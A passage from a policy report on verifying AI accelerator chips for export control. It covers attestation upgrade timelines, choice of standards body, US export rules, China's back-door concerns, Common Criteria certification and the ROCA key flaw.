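How soon a maker could close a gap depends mostly on which part of the chip has to change. This is how the gaps in Nvidia's products appear to divide:

| Work needed | Gaps it could close |
|---|---|
| Firmware update | A newer SPDM version; fixed numbers and meanings for measurements; reports on policy settings and debug mode; longer messages |
| New signing keys or certificates | Endorsement by a second state or a joint authority; a provisional SM2 key |
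| New silicon | An SM2 key in the root of trust; permanent first code that calculates both hashes; protected restart and computing counters; empty fuse slots; an open root of trust; tamper evidence; a fast, fixed reply time for location checks |

The boundaries are approximate, since only Nvidia knows how much unused memory and fuse space its chips have. The ConnectX-7 network card is a precedent for the first two rows. Nvidia added SPDM attestation to it in a firmware release, but the function worked only on secure cards that already had production certificates, because a firmware update could not give a card a trusted identity.

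New firmware could generate a provisional SM2 key on an existing GPU and sign its certificate with the GPU's original key. But if the original key uses an American algorithm, anyone who could forge that algorithm's signatures could also certify a false SM2 key, and the second suite would add no protection. To prevent this, an inspector would have to connect to each GPU and register its SM2 key in person. At ten minutes each, registering 100,000 GPUs would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for ten inspectors. The new key would also depend on firmware that the owner might have compromised, so it would be a stopgap for chips already in service.

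### How long it would take

Software can move from an announcement to a requirement within a year, as Fleet Intelligence did. Firmware support for a new standard can take much longer, even when nothing in the hardware prevents it. DMTF published SPDM 1.2 in November 2021, yet Nvidia's network documentation still listed 1.1 in December 2025. The four-year gap probably reflects a lack of demand more than technical difficulty.

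Features that need new silicon have to wait for a new chip generation. Nvidia announced its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs about two years apart, in May 2020, March 2022 and March 2024. Ampere had an early form of SPDM that amounted to a proof of concept, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), dated July 2023, reports that customers had early access to the finished function on the H100. That was 38 months after Nvidia announced Ampere and 16 months after it announced the H100.

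These dates suggest rough lead times, counted from a finished specification:

| Work | Likely time | If the specification is finished in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | 6–18 months | June 2028 to June 2029 |
| Keys for existing chips | 1–2 years, depending on inspectors | December 2028 to December 2029 |
| New silicon | 2–4 years | December 2029 to December 2031 |

The range for silicon depends on whether a maker can still add the features to its next generation of chips or has already fixed that design and must wait for the one after. The range is close to CNAS's estimate for adequate hardware security. The figures are based only on Nvidia's record, and a company starting without a protected mode or a device key could take longer.

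The Chip Security Act's deadline would probably be December 2027, too early for a new chip designed to a common specification, so exporters would have to use software or audits to comply. Each maker's stopgap then risks becoming permanent, since a company that has already satisfied the regulator has less reason to build a shared replacement.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The association, whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). It also argued that rushing complex, costly features into law could damage global trust in American chips.

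Nvidia may be more relaxed in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the Act's anti-smuggling measures in technical talks, they said something like "yes, of course we can do it". According to Infobae, which relays the interview, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. It is also unclear which measure they meant, and agreeing that the Act's audits are possible would concede little.

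Some evidence besides the H100 prototype supports the location check. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres. But neither Google's tracking nor the prototype has to work against an owner who wants to cheat.

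The association's three adjectives are therefore not equally accurate. "New" is hard to defend for signed firmware reports, which Nvidia's customers have been able to get since at least 2023. "Potentially infeasible" is too strong for those reports and for a basic location check on a cooperative customer's GPU, but fair for a trustworthy count of computing work, which still needs research. "Untested" is the best supported of the three, because nobody has published a test of any of these functions across many thousands of accelerators whose owners were trying to cheat. Some secure data centres also have no internet connection that a location check could use.

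The trade associations want large-scale validation before Congress imposes a requirement. The CAIS Action Fund considers this a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology at that scale until someone requires it. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds could provide part of that validation. Researchers would learn far more if Nvidia published the error rates and let outsiders try to fool the system.

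### Reasons to share a specification, or not to

Cloud customers want attestation for reasons other than governance. A company that runs its model on someone else's servers wants to keep the weights and its users' prompts secret, and it can check a signed report to see whether the protection is on. Large cloud operators also want to know that nobody has altered the components they buy. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components* (2023) lists contributors from Google and Facebook, and a Microsoft employee guided the revision that added a profile of SPDM. A governance profile could build on that text, and the same buyers could require it in their purchase contracts. Their support would probably persuade AMD or Intel more than an appeal to arms control would.

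Smaller chipmakers gain the most from a common format. AMD can sell more easily to customers who already have software that checks Nvidia's GPUs if its chips produce reports that the same software can read. Intel would also benefit because it sells verification as a service and would have more chips to verify. Nvidia has less to gain. Running the verifier and issuing the reference values keeps customers within its own system, and a shared specification would make it easier for them to mix its GPUs with a competitor's.

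Regulation could change Nvidia's incentives. The Chip Security Act may bring the company new compliance costs and reporting obligations, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). If several governments adopt similar laws, one report that satisfies all of them would cost less than a separate tool for each. Nvidia might also prefer its own design to become the standard, since that would spare it most of the work.

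Sales in China give chipmakers a reason not to add location features. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether such features could act as back doors, which Nvidia denies. Foster has since added to the regulator's reasons for concern by announcing a stricter bill for next year, which would require an advanced processor to check its licence before connecting. A buyer who expects reporting to lead to licensing may reject both. There is therefore a commercial reason, as well as a political one, to keep licences in a separate, optional part of the specification.

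Turning on protected mode everywhere would also reduce business for cloud companies that rent out fractions of GPUs. Nvidia's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists two methods of dividing a GPU among several users as unsupported in that mode. A specification that required only a signed firmware report would avoid this problem, since Blackwell GPUs can produce one with protected mode off.

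Chinese makers have the weakest commercial reason to join, since their main customers are at home and cannot easily buy the best American chips. Huawei or Cambricon might still want a recognised report to help sell accelerators abroad, especially if foreign cloud companies start asking for one. Otherwise the demand would have to come from the Chinese government, as part of an agreement that let it query American chips in return. Companies are more likely to sign up to a text they helped write, so the choice of drafting body matters commercially as well as politically.

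## Choosing a standards body that rival firms can join

A governance specification would use standards from several organisations. DMTF publishes SPDM, PCI-SIG publishes TDISP and the IETF publishes the RATS documents, so a change to any of these has to go through the organisation that publishes it. The governance profile itself needs a single standards body where engineers from both Nvidia and Huawei can edit the text.

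### The candidates

The table compares five bodies that could host the specifications. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, and TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

| Body | Who can join | Chinese participation | Who decides | Patent terms | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing Group | Companies, for $15,000 a year with full voting rights | Huawei joined the board in 2016 | Members, by supermajority | Reasonable and non-discriminatory, between members | About 19 months to add NIST's post-quantum algorithms |
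| DMTF | Companies, from $8,000 a year | Huawei, Alibaba, Loongson and others | Working groups, then the board | Free or at a fair rate | 9–25 months between SPDM versions |
| IETF | Anyone, free, as an individual | Huawei engineers help write CoRIM | Rough consensus, without votes | Participants must disclose patents; terms vary | About six years for EAT |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies | China has a vote | National ballot | Free or on reasonable terms | About 13 months for SPDM, from a finished text |
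| TC260 | Chinese organisations; foreign firms in some working groups | Chinese-run | The committee, then the state | Free or on reasonable terms | 8–21 months from public draft to final text for the printer standard |

TC260 has the same weakness as a purely American body, because one government would control the text that its rival had to accept. TC260 would be more useful later, when it could adopt the finished specification as a Chinese national standard.

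The IETF is the easiest body to join, and its drafts are public from the first day. But its participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers or governments, and working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", so neither state would get a formal commitment from the other. The IETF works mainly on internet protocols, which makes it better suited to standardizing the format for reference values than to setting rules about what a chip must measure.

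PCI-SIG and the Open Compute Project have narrower roles. For example, only PCI-SIG can add SM4 to PCIe link encryption. The Open Compute Project, which already has an SPDM profile, generally takes contributions under agreements that include free patent licences. A drafter should check both groups' current member lists before planning joint work there.

### DMTF or the Trusted Computing Group

Most of the companies that would need to agree belong to DMTF. In March 2026 it listed Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Alibaba at its Leadership level, along with the Chinese server makers H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion. Intel and Lenovo were on the board, and the Chinese chipmakers Loongson and Montage were at the cheaper Participation level. Hygon and Cambricon were not on the list.

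According to DMTF, its Participation membership costs $8,000 a year and includes a vote in working groups. Leadership membership costs $14,000 and adds votes in committees and board elections. Any three Leadership members can propose a new working group, so Nvidia, AMD and Huawei could propose one for governance features without paying more than their present dues. Governments can join at half price.

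However, the board must approve the new group, and it has the final vote on everything DMTF releases. In March 2026, American companies held six of its eight seats, and Lenovo and Brazil's Positivo held the other two. A Chinese official could reasonably object to that majority. Leadership members elect the board, so Huawei or Alibaba could stand for a seat, but it would be quicker for the board to promise in advance not to change any text the working group has approved.

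The Trusted Computing Group has a longer record of working with China. It has run a regional forum there since 2009, and Huawei joined Lenovo on its board in May 2016 (Trusted Computing Group, 2016). Its supermajority voting rule makes it harder for a narrow majority to push through a text, but does not guarantee either side a veto. The group says government agencies can take part free of charge but cannot vote. Its main disadvantage is that the profile would consist mostly of choices about SPDM, which belongs to DMTF.

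Patents are a risk in either group. A company could let the working group adopt a technique it has patented, then demand royalties from every chipmaker that uses it, or refuse to license it to rivals at all. DMTF asks all its members to declare essential patents before each release (DMTF, 2025). If nobody makes a claim within 30 days, it publishes the document. Otherwise, it delays publication until it has dealt with the claim. Under an older policy (DMTF, 2001), the board will not ordinarily adopt a submission unless the patent holder offers everyone a licence, either free or at a fair rate.

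A call to members doesn't reach companies outside DMTF, which in March 2026 included Hygon and Cambricon. The Trusted Computing Group's licensing terms likewise apply between members, so a chipmaker outside the group cannot rely on them. All five makers should therefore join whichever group writes the profile, and the group should ask each of them for a free licence to any patent needed to implement the core functions.

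DMTF seems the better choice overall because it owns the protocol, its members include both sides, and it has a proven route to an international standard.

### From an industry text to an international standard

JTC 1 can adopt a specification that another organisation has already finished, which it calls a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). SPDM and TPM 2.0 both became international standards this way. The route has five steps:

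1. An organisation applies to JTC 1 for approval as a submitter. There were 15 approved submitters when Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, described the process.
2. The submitter sends JTC 1 the specification and a report that explains it.
3. National bodies vote on the text as a draft international standard.
4. If national bodies send comments with their votes, a meeting considers them. A final ballot may follow, as OASIS's *Submission for international standardization* notes.
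5. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating national bodies are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China could block the specification alone.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (June 2025) lists DMTF as an approved submitter until February 2030. It lists the Trusted Computing Group's approval only until September 2025, so a drafter should check that the group has renewed it. An organisation without approval can submit its work through the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

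The route is fairly quick. The SPDM project took 386 days, from its start on 13 January 2025, according to the German standards institute (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025), to the day the standard was published, 3 February 2026, according to its Serbian counterpart (ISS, *ISO/IEC 25706:2026*, 2026). But a text can go out of date in that time. DMTF released SPDM 1.4 in May 2025, a month after the international draft of version 1.3.1 appeared.

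The ballot comes too late for a state to negotiate the specification's content. OASIS, another industry consortium, explained in 2023 that a PAS ballot goes to the whole of JTC 1, not to SC 27, its subcommittee of cybersecurity experts. OASIS planned to send SC 27 an early copy of one specification but would not accept substantive technical changes, because its own members had already approved the text.

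This matters for companies that are absent from DMTF, such as Hygon. Hygon has a seat on TC28, the Chinese committee that follows JTC 1's work, according to SESEC's *SACTC28 5th Committee Roster* (2026). It could therefore influence China's vote on the finished profile, but it would first have to join the DMTF working group to change the wording.

If that group started in January 2027 and took a year, makers would have a text to build from in December 2027. An international edition might follow around January 2029. Makers would not have to wait for it, but governments may prefer to cite an ISO/IEC standard in an agreement because their national bodies have voted on it.

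### What American companies may share

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since May 2019. The Commerce Department added Hygon later that year, Cambricon in 2022 and Loongson in 2023. American companies generally need a licence to give a listed firm anything covered by US export rules, including technical information.

The restrictions soon disrupted standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) reports that American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed firms were taking part. Some bodies began to consider the United States a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation told the bureau that its lawyers would probably not let it attend any meeting where a listed firm might be present.

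The bureau temporarily allowed work on 5G standards in 2019, then issued broader rules in 2020 and 2022. In July 2024 it took qualifying standards work outside the export regulations. It reasoned that losing American influence over standards would do more harm to national security than releasing some low-level technology to listed firms.

The current provision is section 734.10(b). In the version in force in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts technology or software that meets three conditions:

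- **Purpose.** The company releases it for a standards-related activity, such as writing, revising or applying a standard, or testing whether products conform to one.
- **Content.** It is absent from the US control list, or appears there only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to certain categories of cryptography or satellite technology.
- **Publication.** The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

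The 2024 rule also removed a requirement that the standard be voluntary. Without that change, the exemption might have stopped applying to a governance specification once Commerce made it compulsory under the Chip Security Act. A standards body may charge for membership or for its documents, as long as any interested member of the public can pay and get them.

The condition on content is the main obstacle. The permitted categories cover the cryptography in an SPDM profile, but they do not include category 3E001, which covers the technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips. The line would probably fall as follows:

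| Activity with a listed Chinese firm | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Writing message formats and rules for algorithms | Exempt if the group intends to publish |
| Comparing test results to find out why two products disagree | Exempt if the details are within the permitted categories |
| Sending an advanced accelerator to a test laboratory in China | Not exempt, because the provision covers technology and software but not hardware |
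| Sharing unpublished design files for an accelerator | Probably needs a licence |
| Opening an accelerator so that both sides can inspect it | May need a licence, because inspection can count as releasing technology |
| Writing a confidential specification for two governments | Not exempt under this provision, because nobody intends to publish it |

Joint testing is therefore possible within limits. Companies often hold "plugfests", where they connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* concludes that the bureau appears to accept these events as standards work, as well as warnings about security flaws related to a standard. For a first test of the governance profile, each maker could keep its accelerators on its own premises and answer challenges over a network, so the engineers would exchange messages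 and error reports but no hardware.

Private conversations are riskier. *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a law firm's note on the 2022 rule, reports that the bureau has warned that one-on-one technical exchanges with a listed firm outside standards work will probably need a licence. The working group should therefore keep minutes that record its intention to publish, and American members should ask the bureau for a written opinion before the first meeting. They should also check the status of a rule that extends the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. The bureau had suspended that rule until 9 November 2026.

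An open root of trust avoids much of the problem, since export rules generally do not cover published source code. If Nvidia and Huawei both used a published design such as Caliptra in their chips, their engineers could discuss that code without revealing how the rest of either company's chip works.

In 2020 China added cryptographic chip design to its own catalogue of restricted technology exports, so a Chinese maker might need a licence to show American engineers an unpublished design for a root of trust. A drafter would need Chinese legal advice on what the current catalogue covers and whether it makes any exception for standards work.

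### How WAPI failed to become a shared standard

China's WAPI shows what can happen when two states bring complete, competing protocols to an international ballot. WAPI is a security method for wireless networks that China published as part of a national standard in 2003 and planned to make compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. It used a secret cipher, which foreign manufacturers could get only by working with selected Chinese companies.

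The US government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China then proposed WAPI as an international standard, competing with 802.11i, the security method that most of the Wi-Fi industry had adopted. In 2006 national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused the supporters of 802.11i of unfair conduct. It later proposed WAPI again, but withdrew the proposal in 2011.

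The two methods did the same job with different messages, so supporting both meant implementing two protocols. The dispute ended without a common standard, and phone makers eventually implemented both protocols for the Chinese market, where regulators expected phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI too.

The TPM standard did better because its designers let countries use their own algorithms with the same set of commands, and China voted for the result in 2015. Secrecy also hurt WAPI. China did not publish WAPI's cipher, now called SM4, until 2006, so foreign engineers could not examine it when China first wanted them to use it.

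For accelerators, the first draft of a single protocol should therefore include both suites, and neither side should propose a secret algorithm. The working group could agree on the fields and messages first, then add each state's algorithms as options. It should avoid a vote between an American and a Chinese proposal for the whole profile.

### Would an open specification answer the fear of back doors?

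On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building in kill switches because hackers could use them too. He contrasted them with monitoring software that a customer chooses to run. That distinction has become harder to maintain since November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

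Security may not have been China's only concern. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after officials judged that domestic chips had become comparable. If China mainly wants to protect its own chipmakers, no specification will persuade it to buy American accelerators, though it might still accept a common format for reports from Chinese ones.

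A specification with open mechanisms and separately agreed policies would partly address the security concern. It could leave out licences, which would remove the official means of shutting down a chip. If the chip signed its reports but did not encrypt them, the owner could read each one before forwarding it. The chip would only answer challenges that the owner passed on, so it would not need to contact anyone on its own.

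Openness cannot show that a chip does nothing else. A rigged chip could hide data in its signatures. Each ECDSA signature contains a value that looks random, and the chip could keep producing signatures until the last eight bits of that value matched a byte of the data to be leaked. This would take about 256 attempts. At one signed report a day, the chip could leak a 32-byte encryption key in 32 days, though an 80-gigabyte model would take 80 billion reports. Someone with access to the reports could read the hidden bytes, but the owner would see only valid signatures. Limiting the number of reports would slow the leak, but only inspecting the hardware could show whether the chip could leak data this way.

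The policies must also be separate in practice. Under the Chip Security Act, the US government would decide what an exported chip has to prove, whether or not the buyer's government agreed. A Chinese official would then see an open location check as a convenient tool for American export control. The concern would be smaller if China could send the same challenges to accelerators in American data centres, and smaller still for chips that Chinese companies make.

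Only the two governments can settle that question, possibly through the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. A drafter should find out whether technical standards are on its agenda. The first request could be for each government to confirm in writing that its chipmakers may join the DMTF working group, and to say what they may discuss there. Neither government would have to accept a limit on its AI development or let anyone query its chips.

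## Certifying chips so that a rival state accepts the result

Once DMTF publishes a governance profile, any chipmaker can claim to follow it, so a rival government will want evidence from someone other than the maker. That evidence must show that the chip follows the protocol, that it can resist attempts to extract its key, and that the chips on sale match the samples a laboratory tested.

A chip can do well on one of these and badly on another. An accelerator could format every SPDM message correctly and still leak its private key to anyone who can disturb its power supply. A maker under State B's control could send the laboratory twenty sound accelerators and then ship ten thousand altered ones.

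An international standard does not supply this evidence by itself. ISO/IEC 11889, the international edition of TPM 2.0, includes C code that defines how a TPM should behave, but it does not require a TPM to meet any particular level of conformance, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library — Part 4* (2015). If a maker cannot follow the code exactly, as with firmware updates, its own version complies if it fits the general description. The Trusted Computing Group therefore runs a separate certification programme, with a conformance test and a security evaluation. A governance specification needs a similar programme whose results both rivals accept.

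### Testing the protocol

A conformance suite sends a device prepared requests and checks the replies. SANBlaze, a test equipment maker, publishes its test cases in *SPDM_V1_4*. In one, the tester and the chip agree on an SPDM version, then the tester sends a list of algorithms labelled with the next version up. The chip must reject the list with a specific error code. Other tests send a message with the wrong length, or two conflicting lists of algorithms. Invalid messages like these are worth testing because attackers send them too. The flaws Quarkslab found in the TPM's reference code also involved a false length.

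The tests recognise SM2, SM3 and SM4, so a Chinese maker could use them. But they follow SPDM, which leaves most functions optional. If a chip reports that it cannot sign anything, the algorithm test checks only that it has selected no signature algorithm, and the chip passes. The tests for certificate banks skip any chip that lacks the commands for managing them. SANBlaze also accepts any listed hash function for measurements, so a chip could sign with SM2, measure with SHA-384 and pass, although the governance profile would forbid that combination. A governance suite should fail a chip that lacks a core function, and it needs extra tests for the rules that the profile adds:

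| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Restart the chip | The restart count in G rises by exactly one |
| Load firmware with one bit changed and a valid test signature | Both the SHA-384 and SM3 measurements change |
| Turn on the invasive debug mode | The next signed report shows it |
| Offer SM2 with SHA-384 | The chip refuses, or the verifier rejects the report |
| Request both certificate chains | Each contains the same serial number and the hash of the other key |

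DMTF has a free tester of its own, the *SPDM Responder Validator* (2022). In 2024 its documentation referred only to SPDM 1.0 to 1.2, and the accompanying *SPDM Conformance Test Suite Guidance* is a work-in-progress draft. The validator uses DMTF's libspdm library, which many chipmakers may also use. If libspdm implements the specification incorrectly, a chip that uses it could have the same error as the validator and still pass. Rival states should therefore run at least two suites written by different teams.

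China uses a companion standard, GM/T 0013, to test whether a module conforms to the TCM interface. The latest edition appears to date from 2021, though a drafter should confirm this with the National Cryptography Administration. China rewrote the TCM's commands in GM/T 0012-2020, so a pass under the 2012 test standard does not show that a module conforms to the current interface. Because GM/T 0013 applies to a separate security module, a Chinese accelerator that reports through SPDM would also need the SPDM tests, even if its root of trust contained a TCM.

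Because these test suites are public, a maker could program a chip to recognise when it is being tested and behave properly only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Testers can make this harder by varying the order and timing of requests, but only examining the design can rule it out.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria, the framework in ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international method for judging whether a product resists attack. An evaluation has four stages:

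1. A group of users, makers or government agencies writes a protection profile. This lists the threats to one type of product and the security requirements that answer them. It is a different document from the governance profile.
2. The maker writes a security target for its own product. It describes exactly which parts the evaluation covers and how they meet the requirements.
3. A licensed laboratory studies the maker's evidence, repeats some of its tests and attempts attacks.
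4. A certifying body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

A certificate must come with the security target and a certification report, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*. The inspectorate needs to read both because the maker decides which parts of the chip are evaluated. If the security target left out the code that installs firmware updates, the chip could earn a valid certificate even if that code let the operator replace the counter.

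The certificate also gives an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level reflects how deeply the laboratory looked, so a chip at EAL5 is not necessarily more secure than one at EAL4. For a root of trust, the useful differences are these:

| Level | Design evidence that evaluators see | Attacker they assume |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | A description of the interfaces and basic design | Basic |
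| EAL4 | Source code or hardware design, matched to the description for a sample of functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | The same, with a more structured design description | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Source code or hardware design matched in full, and a formal model of the security policy | High |

Attack ratings combine the time, expertise, product knowledge, equipment and access to samples that an attack requires. A state that owns the chips belongs in the top category of attacker. The protection profile can require resistance to stronger attacks without raising the other requirements, as smart-card makers often do. That would suit a governance chip, since the laboratory's attacks would reassure a rival more than extra paperwork.

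Common Criteria also partly covers the third question. At the higher levels, evaluators check how the maker controls versions, secures its factories and delivers its products. These checks help if the maker is honest but careless, but they give little assurance against one that wants to deceive the laboratory, because it can behave well during a scheduled visit.

### What states recognise from each other

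The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) saves makers from repeating an evaluation in every country. Authorizing members issue certificates that all the others recognise, while consuming members only recognise them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 authorizing members, including the United States, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and 13 consuming members. Five more consuming members joined between December 2024 and August 2025, bringing the total to 36 (Common Criteria's *News and Events*). China and Russia were not members at the end of 2025.

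Members rely on written rules and also check each other's schemes. When a state applies to issue certificates, experts from existing members observe its certifying body at work on real evaluations, and members periodically reassess each other. They check whether the scheme is competent but do not retest every product.

The CCRA has many members, but they recognise each other's certificates only up to a limited assurance level. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognise evaluation work up to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes and the CCRA's management committee endorses. Without such a profile, they recognise only EAL1 and EAL2. A German EAL5 certificate for a root of trust evaluated without one would therefore count as EAL2 in the United States, and the recognised evidence would not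 include any examination of source code.

Even EAL4 normally assumes an attacker far weaker than a state. Members can also decline to recognise certificates for products that protect classified information. If allies keep that exception among themselves, rival states are unlikely to accept each other's certificates for chips that monitor an arms agreement.

European states have gone further among themselves by replacing their national schemes with an EU-wide one, EUCC. The national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from March 2026. *One year of EUCC*, by atsec, a company that evaluates and certifies products, reports that atsec's certifying arm may now issue EUCC certificates at the equivalent of EAL5. But those states share courts, law and a regulator for the scheme, while the United States and China have nothing similar to settle a dispute over a certificate.

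In 2019 Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria security certificates, citing limited demand and the diminishing relevance of evaluating individual products. It still recognises certificates issued by other members of the scheme.

A governance specification could build on existing Common Criteria work. Another technical community published a collaborative protection profile for dedicated security components in 2020 and circulated drafts of a second version in 2024. These components store keys and perform security functions for a larger system, so the profile is a close match for a root of trust. Common Criteria also announced a shared set of cryptography requirements in February 2025. A drafter should check whether it includes SM2 and SM3, and add them if not.

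### China uses the same criteria

China is outside the CCRA even though it uses the same evaluation method. Its national standard, GB/T 18336-2024, adopts the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 15408, and the parts that Code of China lists are labelled "IDT", for identical. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology Information technology security assessment criteria Part 3* (2024), which covers assurance, took effect on 1 November 2024. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore already work from the same protection profile and use the same terms.

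They may soon have different editions, however. A new edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), came out in May 2026. That month ISO (2026) also published a new edition of the evaluation method and withdrew the 2022 one. Until China adopts the new texts, a joint protection profile should name the 2022 edition.

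The certifying institutions are harder to reconcile. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which tests and certifies products against GB/T 18336, has been linked by outside researchers to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Center also certifies network and security products. The National Security Agency runs the US Common Criteria body, the National Information Assurance Partnership. Full recognition would require each government to accept security judgments from an organisation close to its rival's intelligence services.

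China has separate rules for products whose main purpose is cryptography. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) describes a regulator that issued the certificates and ran the only test laboratory. At the time, it was illegal to sell or use foreign encryption products in China.

The rules have since loosened somewhat. Under the Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, and regulations revised in 2023, certification is voluntary for most commercial products but remains compulsory for listed products that affect national security or the public interest. The law also bars cryptography officials from demanding source code from companies or from the bodies that test and certify their products. Outside organisations can now do testing if the regulator approves them.

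China's catalogue of products for cryptographic certification includes the TCM but does not appear to have an entry for accelerators, so a maker would probably have to certify the root of trust as a security chip or cryptographic module. In 2015 the regulator would not certify a common chip that ran the Chinese algorithms in software. If a similar rule still applies, the stopgap of adding an SM2 key to an existing GPU through a firmware update could not be certified in China.

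The data centre may need an assessment too. The National Cryptography Administration's rules for assessing the use of commercial cryptography, *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), apply to systems that Chinese law requires to be protected with it. Operators must have these systems assessed regularly by a body that the administration has approved. The assessment covers the whole system, so State A should not treat a pass as certification of each accelerator.

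### Certifying the cryptography separately

Governments also test cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and run algorithms. The American and Canadian governments jointly validate modules under FIPS 140-3, which takes most of its requirements from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. That standard has four levels that require increasing protection against physical attack, and the highest requires tamper response.

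ISO relates the levels to the places where people use modules, from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". Guards may protect an accelerator in State B's data centre, but they work for the party that State A suspects. The protection profile should therefore treat the chip's location as unprotected.

China's counterpart to ISO/IEC 19790, GM/T 0028, has the same four-level structure, and laboratories apply it using *Requirements for security testing of cryptographic modules* (GM/T 0039-2024). As with Common Criteria, the editions no longer match, because China issued that test standard in December 2024, before the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 appeared. The British Standards Institution's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. Test requirements for cryptographic modules* describes the laboratory methods for the 2025 edition. It also specifies the evidence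 that a maker must supply, which gives both sides a shared list of documents to start from.

The larger difference is in the algorithms. An American validation covers those that NIST approves, and a Chinese certificate covers SM2, SM3 and SM4, so neither is enough to certify a report that carries both signatures. Querying the accelerator in two SPDM runs helps because each run uses one algorithm suite and could count as a separate service. The maker would need to show both laboratories that a failure in one service cannot expose the other's key.

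### Chinese chips in Western laboratories

Chinese companies have already had security chips certified in the West. The chip designer CEC Huada had one version of its CIU9872B smart-card chip certified in Norway in November 2017, according to sec-certs, a database of security certificates. The Dutch scheme certified another version in April 2020 (*Comparing certificates*). Both certificates were valid for five years and have expired.

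Huada gave Western evaluators enough evidence about a Chinese design that two NATO members were willing to certify it. But a smart-card chip is much smaller than an AI accelerator, and Huada wanted to sell to customers who asked for a certificate. Neither government was relying on the chip to monitor a treaty. Each version of the chip also needed its own certificate, which would be a burden for accelerators that receive frequent firmware updates.

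Conversely, there appears to be no public case of a Chinese certifying body approving an American accelerator or its root of trust, though Chinese bodies may have certified simpler foreign products. The 2015 rules gave foreign makers of encryption hardware little reason to seek Chinese certification, and they may also have been reluctant to reveal their designs.

### ROCA, a flaw in certified chips

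In October 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in security chips from the German company Infineon. The affected products included TPMs and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or above, and some had passed FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The flaw dated from 2012 or earlier.

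An RSA public key contains N = p × q, where p and q are secret prime numbers. Infineon's code library saved time by choosing only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random. In a 2,048-bit key, p is 1,024 bits long and should be almost entirely unpredictable. But M takes up about 971 of those bits, which leaves about 53 for k, and the choice of a adds only about 255. That comes to roughly 308 unpredictable bits. An attacker could exploit the structure to factor N in at most about 100 years of processor time, and could spread that work over rented computers for tens of thousands of dollars.

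The flaw can be detected from the public key. M is a multiple of 11, and 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Any power of 65537 leaves 10 or 1, so p, q and N do too. An ordinary N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so one in five would match this pattern by chance. Similar checks with 13 and 37 reduce this to 1 in 120, and the researchers added more primes until false alarms were negligible.

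The laboratories had reason to be satisfied with the chips' random number generators, but the library used the numbers in a flawed way. Infineon kept its method secret, so few people could study it. The researchers found the pattern by generating a large number of keys and examining their statistics.

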